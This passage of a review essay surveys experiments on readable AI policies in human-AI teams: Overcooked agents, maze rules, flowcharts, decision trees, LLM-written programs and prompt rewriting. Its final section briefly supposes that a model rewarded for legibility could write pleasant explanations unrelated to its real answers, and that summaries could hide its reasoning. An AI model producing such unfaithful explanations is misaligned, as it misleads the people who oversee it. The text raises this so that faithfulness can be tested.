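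These results may not apply to cooks, who have to read while steering around a partner. An operator choosing between plans for several vehicles can read about each plan before acting and use the explanation to decide. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers and found five types of team, which differ in how members depend on each other and communicate. They question whether findings transfer from one type to another.

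### What separates gains from losses

Time pressure probably explains much of the difference between operators and *Overcooked* players. It may also explain part of the difference between the two *Overcooked* experiments, because Wang and colleagues ran the game at half the speed that Fernandes and Sardinha used. To measure the effect of time pressure, an experiment would have to show the same messages at several speeds.

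Expertise seems to matter because skilled players can often anticipate the agent without help. The experts in Paleja's study already worked quickly, and Wang's players gained nothing from predictions in the kitchen where roles were obvious. Beginners can also learn to anticipate a particular agent as they get used to it, so its messages may become less useful to them. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier study in which people preferred an AI teammate that volunteered information, but found too many messages distracting once the team had settled into a pattern. An agent could therefore send fewer messages over time, or let players turn them off.

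Messages should also be short. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that transparency can reduce workload by sparing people guesswork, but that overlong descriptions can increase it. Paleja's novices benefited from a phrase but not from a decision tree, although the tree also contained different information. Many people ignored the burger-making agent's messages even though they were under ten words, so brevity alone is not enough. Position may matter as much as length. Wang's arrows appeared on the floor where players were already looking, while Fernandes and Sardinha's text was at the bottom of the screen.

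Finally, the message has to predict what the agent will do. Wang's random arrows did not help, and the agent that announced plans and then dropped them frustrated some of its partners. Fernandes and Sardinha propose an agent that commits to a subtask for more than one time step, so that its announcements are more reliable. But this could also make it less useful in the kitchen, because it would still bring an onion if the person had unexpectedly filled the pot first.

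## Can people learn or change a strategy from an agent's written rules?

People have done small tasks better with an agent's written rules, especially when a rule was short and contained only what applied to the new problem. The evidence that readable policies help people change an agent's behaviour is weaker. The main experiment used two kitchens, and only one showed a benefit from editing the policy rather than just viewing it.

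Suppose Blue reads that Green will "bring whatever the pot lacks". Blue might use this rule to cook better with any partner, predict what Green will do next, or rewrite the rule to change Green's behavior. These are separate abilities, since Blue could adopt the rule without knowing how Green will apply it in a crowded kitchen, or predict Green's moves without being able to change them.

### Doing the task better

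Srivastava and colleagues, whose agents write rules from their best and worst attempts, tested whether people could use those rules. They asked 50 university students to get through a 7 × 7 maze in as few steps as possible. The students could see only the cells they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. Coloured cells gave the same hints as in the agents' mazes, such as red for south.

One group had no help. The other two received information about a different maze with the same colour scheme. One of them saw a picture with an arrow in every cell showing the best move, and the other read a rule that an agent had written, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH".

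Students with a rule solved the new maze in fewer steps than the other groups, and they found the rule significantly more useful than students with the picture found the picture. The picture contained far more information, but most of it applied only to the old maze, since the arrows in uncoloured cells were no guide to a maze with different walls. To benefit from the picture, students had to notice that the arrow in every red cell pointed south and ignore most of the others, whereas the agent had already picked out this pattern for students who received the rule.

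The experiment therefore compares a summary with raw detail as much as it compares words with pictures. A picture of a single red cell with an arrow pointing south might have worked as well as the written summary. A full list of an agent's moves would probably teach strategy poorly because it is also raw detail.

In a second study, 20 people rebuilt images of coloured shapes from a language model's descriptions. Each person worked from five original descriptions, which could be long and mix several ways of giving coordinates, and five that the model wrote after receiving a learned rule. People were faster and more accurate with the rule-based descriptions, although only 55% preferred them. They benefited from clearer descriptions but never saw the rule, so the study doesn't show that they learned a strategy.

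In the third study, 12 people took over the agents' task of describing bird photographs for an image generator. Six of them received a rule that agents had learned for matching the bird's colours, its species or the background. The rules led to significantly better images for colours and species. One person without a rule wrote "A barbed wire is an uncomfortable stop for a bird," while a person whose rule was to describe the colouring accurately mentioned the same bird's bright red chest and black wings. But people could also learn from such a rule what earned points, so those without rules might have done as well if someone had told them to get the colours right.

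Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that learned rules can be too vague and that people may trust a rule they shouldn't. One rule for the bird task was to convey the mood of the scene, such as "the serenity of a snowy day". The studies did not measure whether people could recognise a bad rule.

### Turning a learned strategy into a flowchart

People can also learn from a policy that no agent wrote down, if someone translates it into words. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) did this in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* for a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. The monkey gains or loses points at each of three steps. Before it moves, the player can click on any location to reveal its value, but loses a point for each click. A good strategy finds a good path with few clicks.

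The researchers produced their flowcharts in three steps:

1. Software calculates the best strategy for clicking. The strategy has to cover more than 16 million possible states of the player's knowledge, so nobody could read it as a list.
2. A program called AI-Interpret groups similar examples of the strategy's choices and searches for a short logical rule that reproduces them and earns nearly as many points. If it finds none, it drops the group that is hardest to describe and tries again.
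3. The researchers translate the rule by hand into yes-or-no questions and arrange them as a flowchart.

In one version of the game, the largest gains and losses came at the last step, where a location could be worth up to 48 points. A player following the flowchart clicks on these locations until a 48 appears, then stops clicking and moves. Each of the six locations has a one-in-four chance of holding a 48, so the chance of at least one 48 is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or 82%. Clicking lower down is mostly a waste, because no value there exceeds 8.

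In another version, the large values came at the first step, and the flowchart's instruction was to reveal all the first-step values before moving. The table gives medians for players with and without a flowchart.

| Position of the large values | Players | Clicks that fit the flowchart, without → with | Score as a share of the best strategy's, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 83.2% → 92.1% |
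| First step | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 75.8% → 81.1% |

The increase in score was statistically significant in the first version but not in the second (*p* = .14). Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the second version was easier to begin with, because people naturally look at immediate rewards.

Players with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while players without one earned a bonus for points. The bonus may therefore explain some of the extra agreement with the flowchart. The scores are better evidence that the flowchart helped, because players without one scored lower even though they were the ones paid for points.

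Because the flowchart stayed on the screen during the test, the results show that people can follow a strategy in this form, but not that they would remember it or use it elsewhere. In another experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues found that flowcharts improved decisions more than conventional training, in which people get feedback on their performance and learn the right choice after a mistake.

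### Predicting what the agent will do

To predict what an agent will do, a person needs to know its actual strategy, including its bad habits. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to summarise a strategy in text. Software puts each observation and action into words, then GPT-4 Turbo reads the record of many episodes and writes the summary. For example, one summary described a short-sighted agent as following the wall on its right.

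The researchers tested the summaries on 192 people. Each participant either read a text summary of an agent or watched a highlight reel selected by an existing method, then chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

However, 75.5% of participants preferred the text when they compared the two kinds of summary. People who read the text were also more confident in identifying the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate. The test was fairly easy, because one agent was purposeful, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. Recognising an agent in a video is also easier than forecasting its next move.

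In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) asked 231 people to watch short videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and predict its next actions. Each person made four predictions without an explanation, then repeated the task with the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified text with indentation, or program code.

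People got an estimated 1.1 more of the four predictions right with a tree than with ordinary text, and 1.3 more than with simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. One likely reason the tree worked better is that readers can follow a single branch to an action and ignore the others, whereas with text they have to work out which sentences apply.

The best format depended on the reader. People with little experience of computer science improved more with simplified text than with a tree or code. Some people who couldn't follow the code found it more harmful than helpful, including one who began to doubt their first answer.

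Teams of agents are harder to predict, because each agent acts on what it can see and there is no shared clock. Suppose one robot puts out a fire, then joins a second robot to clear some rubble, while a third treats a victim elsewhere. The records show that the fire was put out before the rubble was cleared, but not whether the victim was treated before then. The method in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) would keep this distinction in its explanation: the fire must be out before the robots clear the rubble, and the victim may need treatment first.

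The first study compared this method with one that explains each agent separately and leaves the reader to combine the results. With the new summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the older method (*d* = 0.96). In a second study, 21 people used explanations to make predictions, such as what the robots would do after a given task. The effect sizes were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0.

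Neither study included a group without explanations, so the results don't show how much an explanation adds. The older method could leave out the links between agents that people needed to answer the questions, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Still, the findings suggest that an explanation of a team has to cover how the agents depend on each other. They also suggest that readers can handle "may" as well as "must", because the uncertain conditions did not slow them down.

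### Changing a teammate's strategy

A person who understands an agent may still be unable to change how it behaves. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe an *Overcooked* player who tried to save walking by passing onions across the central counter. The agent, which Carroll and colleagues had trained, had not learned to do this. It froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the player gave up on passing onions and let each cook work alone, the team scored 40.

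The researchers then tested whether people could improve a teammate by editing its policy. They divided 50 people into five groups of ten, and each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, the cooks can work alone, but they have a reason to share because dishes that mix ingredients earn more.

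| Group | Agent's policy | Between rounds | Significant improvement over four rounds in Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person views and edits the tree | Yes |
| Retraining | Decision tree | Software retrains the agent for five minutes using the person's recent play, then shows the tree | Yes |
| Viewing | Decision tree that never changes | The person views the tree | No |
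| Hidden tree | The same unchanging tree | The person sees nothing of the policy | No |
| Black box | Neural network that never changes | The person sees nothing of the policy | No |

People in the editing group had as much time as they wanted to change the tree's questions, the actions at the ends of its branches and the probability of each action. In Optional Collaboration, their best scores were significantly higher than those of people who could only view the tree. In Forced Coordination, they had no significant advantage over people who could only view it, and no group improved significantly over the four rounds.

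The black-box group scored highest overall. In Forced Coordination, it scored significantly higher than every other group, although several people who edited their agent outscored everyone in the black-box group in the last two rounds. In Optional Collaboration, its lead over the editing group was not significant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because the black-box agent, a neural network, was much better at cooking than the tree from the start.

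Comparing players who could see the agent's tree with players who couldn't is a fairer test of whether reading a policy helps, because both groups had exactly the same agent. Paleja and colleagues found no direct benefit to performance from seeing the tree. But with ten people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trees were also small, one with two possible endings and the other with three, so players could probably work out much of the strategy by watching.

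Some people rated the editing tool as good and others as poor. In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more. In Forced Coordination, the editing group's scores dropped after the first round, then rose again. The researchers suggest that these teams were still working out how to coordinate, and that more rounds might have shown further gains.

Participants edited a diagram, in which each change has a definite meaning. Most people would find it easier to type a new line into a language policy, but the software then has to interpret that line. Tambwekar and colleagues tested this interpretation step with an older kind of neural network. People designed a decision tree for a taxi or a car on a highway, then described it in ordinary words. The network converted each description back into a tree. It got every part right in 87% of cases for the taxi and 81%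 for the car, so in nearly one case in five the car would have started with a policy that the person did not intend.

Current language models are much better at following instructions, but someone who edits a language policy still needs to check how the agent behaves afterwards. They can do this by playing another round, and possibly by reading the agent's reasoning text.

### Adapting without written rules

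Teammates can also adapt by watching each other. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a version of *Overcooked* with three possible dishes. Each cook has to contribute one ingredient, so both must settle on the same dish, and they can't communicate explicitly.

The training has three stages:

1. The researchers start with simple cooks that follow fixed strategies and take no account of their partner.
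2. The software trains a second set of agents to work with these cooks. The new agents learn to wait, see which dish their partner chooses and follow.
3. The software trains the final agent with these followers. Because they tend to wait, it learns to choose a dish early and let them join in.

The agents from each stage stay fixed during the next, so that two agents can't develop a private code by learning together. When the researchers instead trained pairs together, the pairs succeeded in every episode, but the same agents succeeded in only about 19% of episodes with unfamiliar partners.

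The final agent also learned to gather information through its actions. When its partner could make only some of the dishes, the agent often picked up one ingredient and held it. If the partner could not use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable dish in 61% of episodes. It succeeded in only 21% of the episodes in which it switched, but it never succeeded without switching.

Biswas and colleagues then asked 25 people to play ten episodes with this agent and ten with PACE, an earlier agent that also adapts to its partner. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (*d* = 0.48). The delivery rate tended to rise over the five episodes of a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less rushed with the new agent and rated it more adaptive.

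These results show that a team can adapt without readable text, but neither agent explained itself, so we can't conclude that text is useless. A message such as "Let's make the tomato salad" might have settled the choice at once. People also have less control over an agent that adapts this way. A player can influence it by reaching for a different ingredient, but cannot instruct it never to use tomatoes. The player also cannot pass on what the agent has learned to someone else, whereas Srivastava and colleagues did so with the maze rules.

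### What happens when the rules get longer?

Most of these tasks were small, and most of the rules fitted into a few sentences or a simple diagram. The maze rules covered only two colour hints. The more complicated cases suggest that people would find the rules for a larger task harder to use.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested a third version of the monkey game, in which the values were equally variable at every step. Its flowchart was more complex because the player sometimes had to check the top of a path and then return to the lower steps. The researchers gave everyone extra training, and the experiment took 51 minutes on average, up from about ten for the first version. Even so, the median player with the flowchart followed it for only 54.0% of clicks, compared with 33.5% for players without it.

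Boggess and colleagues used a scenario with four agents and four tasks to test their explanations on people. They also ran the method, without human participants, on a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks. In the warehouse, the method's answers about when robots perform a task contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely did. Such an answer may be accurate, but a person could hardly use it to predict when robots will perform the task.

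Admoni and colleagues likewise tested their summaries on people with a game in which the agent only has to fetch a key and unlock a door. For a longer survival game, in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, they had experts judge the summaries instead. The experts agreed with most of the text, but that doesn't show whether a newcomer could use the summaries to predict the agent or play better.

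## Does a readable policy perform worse?

In small games and simulations, readable policies often score about as well as neural networks, and sometimes better. They have done clearly worse on tasks that need fine motor control. Most of the experiments compare one learned policy with another, which doesn't quite measure how much performance a policy loses by being readable.

### Defining the cost

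Let J(π) be the average reward an agent earns with policy π. Let Π be the set of all possible policies, and Π_R the part of that set that people can read. The cost of readability is the difference between the best scores in the two sets:

Cost = (highest J(π) in Π) − (highest J(π) in Π_R)

This cost can't be negative, because every readable policy also belongs to Π. If the best policy in Π is readable, the cost is zero. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) derives the same result for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. The paper deliberately leaves "readable" undefined, since it depends on the task and the audience. The result holds under any definition, but the size of the cost depends on which definition is used.

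However, a learning method rarely finds the best policy in a set. Dziugaite and colleagues divide a learned classifier's error into the error of the best classifier in the set and the extra error from learning with limited data. The same division works for policies, as in this invented example, which assumes that the network could represent any policy.

| | Neural network | Readable policy |
|---|---|---|
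| Best possible score | 100 | 96 |
| Points lost in learning | 12 | 4 |
| Score of the learned policy | 88 | 92 |

The loss from readability is 4 points, yet the readable policy scores 4 points more. Short rules are less able to fit chance patterns in the training data, so the learner's performance may drop less, especially in new situations.

Readable policies can also be harder to find. Training can adjust a network's weights in tiny steps, but replacing one question in a decision tree may change the agent's behaviour abruptly. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for learning tree policies, calls the task "notoriously difficult". Fitting a tree to a fixed set of recorded decisions is not enough, because changing the tree affects which situations the agent meets later.

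*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) comes closest to measuring how much performance is lost by making a policy readable. It reports a search for the best tree with at most three questions before each action, in 13 small environments, and compares these trees with the best policy of any kind. Eight trees came close to the optimum and the other five fell well short, although the paper concludes that small environments involve no trade-off. The search was limited to two hours per environment and proved in only seven that no better tree of that size existed, so some of the shortfall may be due to the search missing better trees.

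### A weaker agent can make a stronger team

The definition above holds the partner's behavior fixed, but a person may play differently after reading the agent's policy. The team's score can therefore rise even if the agent's own ability falls. For example, if the team makes one fewer soup each time the two cooks clash, a person who uses the policy to avoid clashes could save more soups than the agent's weaker play loses.

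| Soups per round | Black-box agent | Readable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's contribution | 8 | 7 |
| Person's contribution | 4 | 4 |
| Lost to clashes | 3 | 1 |
| Team's score | 9 | 10 |

The team with the readable agent makes one more soup, even though the agent itself makes one fewer. If reading the policy took the person as long as making two soups, the team's total would drop to eight and the advantage would disappear.

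Paleja and colleagues' kitchen experiment did not show this pattern, since teams with the black-box agent scored highest overall. A designer may also be able to prevent clashes while keeping the stronger agent. The arrows Wang and colleagues drew on the kitchen floor raised scores with black-box partners. A readable policy therefore has to outperform a black-box policy paired with a good forecast.

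### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her argument is strongest for structured data, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests, where each column already means something.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules with similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

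- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

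Rudin explains why such lists may exist for many problems. Her explanation relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Limited data often can't show which of these models is better. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though it doesn't guarantee that a particular problem has one.

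Readability can also improve accuracy during development. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

The COMPAS comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that people could interpret it if its owner published the formula. She also cites broader comparisons in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. But all of these models make one prediction from a few facts, while an agent makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

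### What short rules may leave out

A trade-off between readability and performance is most plausible when the useful information has no convenient name. In the driving game Car Racing, each image has 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 27,648 numbers. A rule about one of those numbers would tell a reader almost nothing. Rudin accepts that short rules about pixels make little sense, but points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples, such as the head of a known species of bird. These classifiers were about as accurate as the black-box networks they came from. A reader can see which parts the classifier matched, but a neural network still learned what counts as a match.

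Control raises a similar problem. A walking robot has to set the force at each joint many times a second, and the right force may depend on small differences in balance that nobody would describe in words. Planning can also require more detail than a short rule contains. For example, Srivastava and colleagues' language model solved no mazes using its written rules alone.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that some control tasks need much larger decision trees than others. A tree needed only four leaves, the endpoints that each specify an action, to balance a pole on a cart almost perfectly, and 16 to control a pendulum. To swing the pole up and then balance it, the tree needed at least 64. A person could trace one decision through a balanced 64-leaf tree by answering six questions, but would have to study all 64 leaves to learn the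 whole strategy. A tree can therefore still help someone investigate a single mistake when it is too large for them to learn the whole strategy from it.

### Rules and programs against neural networks

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a neural network to find readable rules. Their method, NUDGE, has three steps:

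1. A neural network learns to play the game.
2. Software builds candidate rules by adding one condition at a time, and keeps the rules that best match the network's choices.
3. Further training gives each rule a numerical weight that determines its influence.

NUDGE plays games using readable rules, one of which moves the agent right if it has no key and the key is to its right. On the three original games, NUDGE scored higher than the neural network in one, varied less between runs in another and learned faster in the third. The two agents differed most when the researchers changed the games without retraining either one.

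| Change to the game | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Larger world with five enemies instead of one | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Treasure chests in different colours | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Fish that are safe or dangerous by colour instead of size | −0.37 | 3.26 |

For the fish game, the researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules, but could not make an equivalent edit to the network. That result shows how useful an editable policy can be, but the rules didn't adapt by themselves. The other two games involved no edits, so they are better evidence that the rules generalised.

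These games suited NUDGE because Delfosse and colleagues designed them to require logical reasoning. Both kinds of agent also received a list of objects and their properties, so neither had to learn to recognize objects. The policy also depended on how much weight each rule had. When the researchers gave every rule the same weight, the average score in the treasure game fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as acting at random. Someone who read the rules but ignored the weights would badly misjudge how the agent played.

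Language models can write policies directly as programs. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini reads earlier programs, their scores and images of how they performed. It then diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new version. The software keeps the 16 best programs for further revision. The table compares these programs with neural networks trained by PPO. Scores are averages on unfamiliar landing sites and tracks, and higher is better.

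| Game | Starting program | Program after revision | Neural network (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.653 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Car Racing | 17.6 | 96.4 | 94.5 |

The program nearly matched the network on one game and slightly outperformed it on the other. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but the network might improve with more. Car Racing is a counterexample to the argument about vision because the program worked from the images, though the game's simple track is much easier to interpret than a real street.

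Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to review the programs, and the students said they could understand the code. Having them predict the car's next move would be a stronger test.

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) reports the widest comparison. Its method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a description of what the agent can observe and do, and the code that calculates the agent's reward. The model writes ten policies in Python. After the software tests them, the model comments on the best one and uses that comment to write the next set. The researchers compared PromptPO's final scores with those of the best standard reinforcement learning method for each task.

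| Type of task | Number of tasks | Result for the written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated grid mazes | 5 | Equal |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 1 | Equal |
| Robot arm, controlled by moving its hand | 4 | Higher in one, at least equal in the rest |
| Simulated bodies and machines, controlled by forces | 6 | Lower in four, at least equal in two |
| Insulin doses, pandemic rules and merging traffic | 3 | Higher in two, at least equal in one |

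The programs matched or beat reinforcement learning in 15 of 19 tasks, though two of the ties were mazes that neither method solved. The programs also needed fewer attempts in 14 tasks, and fewer than a tenth as many in 11 of those.

The two groups of robot tasks best support the argument about fine control. The programs did well when they could specify where the robot's hand should go, and usually lost when they had to set the forces at the joints. The tasks themselves also differed, since opening a drawer is unlike running, so the type of action may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest a sensible compromise in which a readable program chooses the movement and a separate controller works out the forces.

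The maze programs were readable and could still plan many moves ahead, because they ran a planning algorithm at every step instead of following a list of moves. A programmer could check that algorithm but still be unable to predict the next move without repeating the calculation. Such a program might suit a reviewer much better than a teammate.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because Gemini had already learned a great deal about programming and control, while the neural networks started untrained. In an early test, Gemini reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers switched to a new maze. The results show that a language model's existing knowledge can make good programs easy to find, but not that programs are easier to find than network weights when both searches start from scratch.

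### Rewriting a prompt instead of training the weights

Text can compete with reinforcement learning on efficiency too. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the prompt-rewriting program that Ray and Goyal later used in their search test. It works in a loop:

1. The program selects an existing prompt and tries it on a few practice examples.
2. A language model reads the record of each attempt and any feedback, such as an error message, then proposes a revised prompt.
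3. If the revision does better on those examples, the program tests it more widely and adds it to the collection.

GEPA can keep a prompt with a lower average score if it does better on some examples. Suppose one prompt scores 80 and 30 on two examples, while another scores 60 on both. The second has the higher average, but GEPA keeps both as starting points for further revisions because the first may contain a useful lesson about the example where it scored 80.

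Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning using GRPO on six tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA did 6% better on average and 20% better at most, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. They argue that a written record offers more to learn from than a single number. A reward of zero shows only that a program failed, but an error message can also show which line is faulty.

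The improved prompts contain lessons a person could use, but they can be much longer to read. One prompt began as a single sentence asking for a search query and ended as a long guide. It included advice to search for the whole region when the question concerns the region but the first document gives the population of only one parish.

GEPA's prompt guides a language model whose abilities remain in weights that nobody can read, so its lead does not show that a fully readable policy beat a black-box one. A developer could also both train the weights and revise the prompt, and the best combination would score at least as high as the best prompt alone. Most of the tasks involved answering a question rather than acting over many steps, and GEPA brought no clear gain in the text games that Ray and Goyal tested.

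### Reasoning before play instead of during it

Zhang and colleagues put their *Overcooked* agent's strategy into code before play so that the agent could respond quickly. They left one language-model agent out of their games with people because it was too slow.

The Co-π-tree method uses one tree to predict what the partner will do next and another to choose the agent's action based on that prediction. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner seems likely to serve it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one. GPT-4o revises the trees over ten rounds, and the software keeps a revision only if it scores at least as well as the best version so far.

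In one kitchen, the method corrected a mistake much like Green's. The first tree sent an empty-handed agent to fetch a plate whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. The revised tree sent the agent for a plate only when every pot was full. With this and other repairs, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7.

The researchers then paired the tree with AI partners it had not played with before. The table compares its scores with those of COLE, which had the highest overall average among the neural-network methods, and CausalPlan, which had the highest among the methods that query a language model during play. Each figure is the average of the scores from the two starting positions.

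| Kitchen | COLE | CausalPlan | Co-π-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 154 | 172 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 147 | 154 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 86 | 107 | 117 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 169 | 240 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 41 | 49 | 49 |
| Average | 119 | 144 | 154 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 35.4% improvement over the average of all eight competing methods, including some weak ones. In their published results, the tree scored 29% higher than COLE and 6% higher than CausalPlan. Even a 6% lead is a good result for a policy that also responds much faster. In these kitchens, the readable policy did not appear to perform worse than the neural networks in the study, although a better network might exist.

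A fixed tree is faster but somewhat less flexible. In Forced Coordination, a tree could overfit to how its practice partner handed over items. When the researchers moved agents to unfamiliar kitchens, the agent that kept querying a language model retained the largest share of its performance, because it could make a new plan.

The tree was also hard to read in places. The first version had one branch for fetching an onion when a pot had room and another for fetching a plate when soup was ready. Both conditions could be true at once, so a reader had to know which branch took priority.

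Co-π-tree also played with 20 people, and averaged a higher score in all five kitchens than versions that made less use of predictions about the partner. This is evidence that a readable policy can be a good partner. The researchers do not report showing the tree to the players, so the result is not evidence that reading the policy helps.

### Reasoning text that helps the model but not the reader

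When the readable text is a model's reasoning rather than its policy, the version that most improves the model may be unpleasant for a person to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested this with questions about which events happened at the same time.

Researchers trained four small models on worked answers that included reasoning. The first set used the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. GPT-4o-mini turned that reasoning into summaries of under 100 words for the second set and into explanations for the third. For the fourth set, a program produced short, correct reasoning by picking out the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people then rated each kind of text.

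| Reasoning text | "I could follow each step", from 1 to 5 | Mental demand of reading it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's original text | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct reasoning from a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

DeepSeek-R1's original text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but readers found it the hardest to follow. The program's reasoning was the easiest to follow and improved the models least.

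Length may account for part of both results, because a longer text gives a model more to learn from and a reader more to get through. The readers also only rated the text and didn't have to find mistakes in it. The experiment used one kind of question and models with at most eight billion parameters, so the same conflict may not occur in larger models or in agents.

A model learns to write in the style of its training examples, so training on the summaries was a simple way to teach legible reasoning. In most cases it cost some accuracy. A developer could instead reward a model directly for both qualities while it practises:

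Training reward = score for the answer + β × legibility

Here β sets how much legibility counts in the reward. If β is zero, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, and the text could drift towards whatever wording leads to correct answers. Bhambri and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned better from incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers, so text can be useful without making sense to a person. In their own experiments, however, deliberately incorrect reasoning was among the worst training material.

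A higher β should make the text easier to read, but it may also make the model somewhat less accurate. The model could also learn to write pleasant explanations that have little to do with its answers, so developers would need to test faithfulness separately from legibility.

Another solution is to write one text for the model and another for people. According to Bhambri and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce reasoning text, a summary and an answer, and people see the summary instead of the reasoning. This lets the model reason in whatever form works best. However, the summary can leave out important information, as final answers often did in Young's hint experiment. Keeping the original text would let an investigator check for omissions, even if few other people would want to read it.
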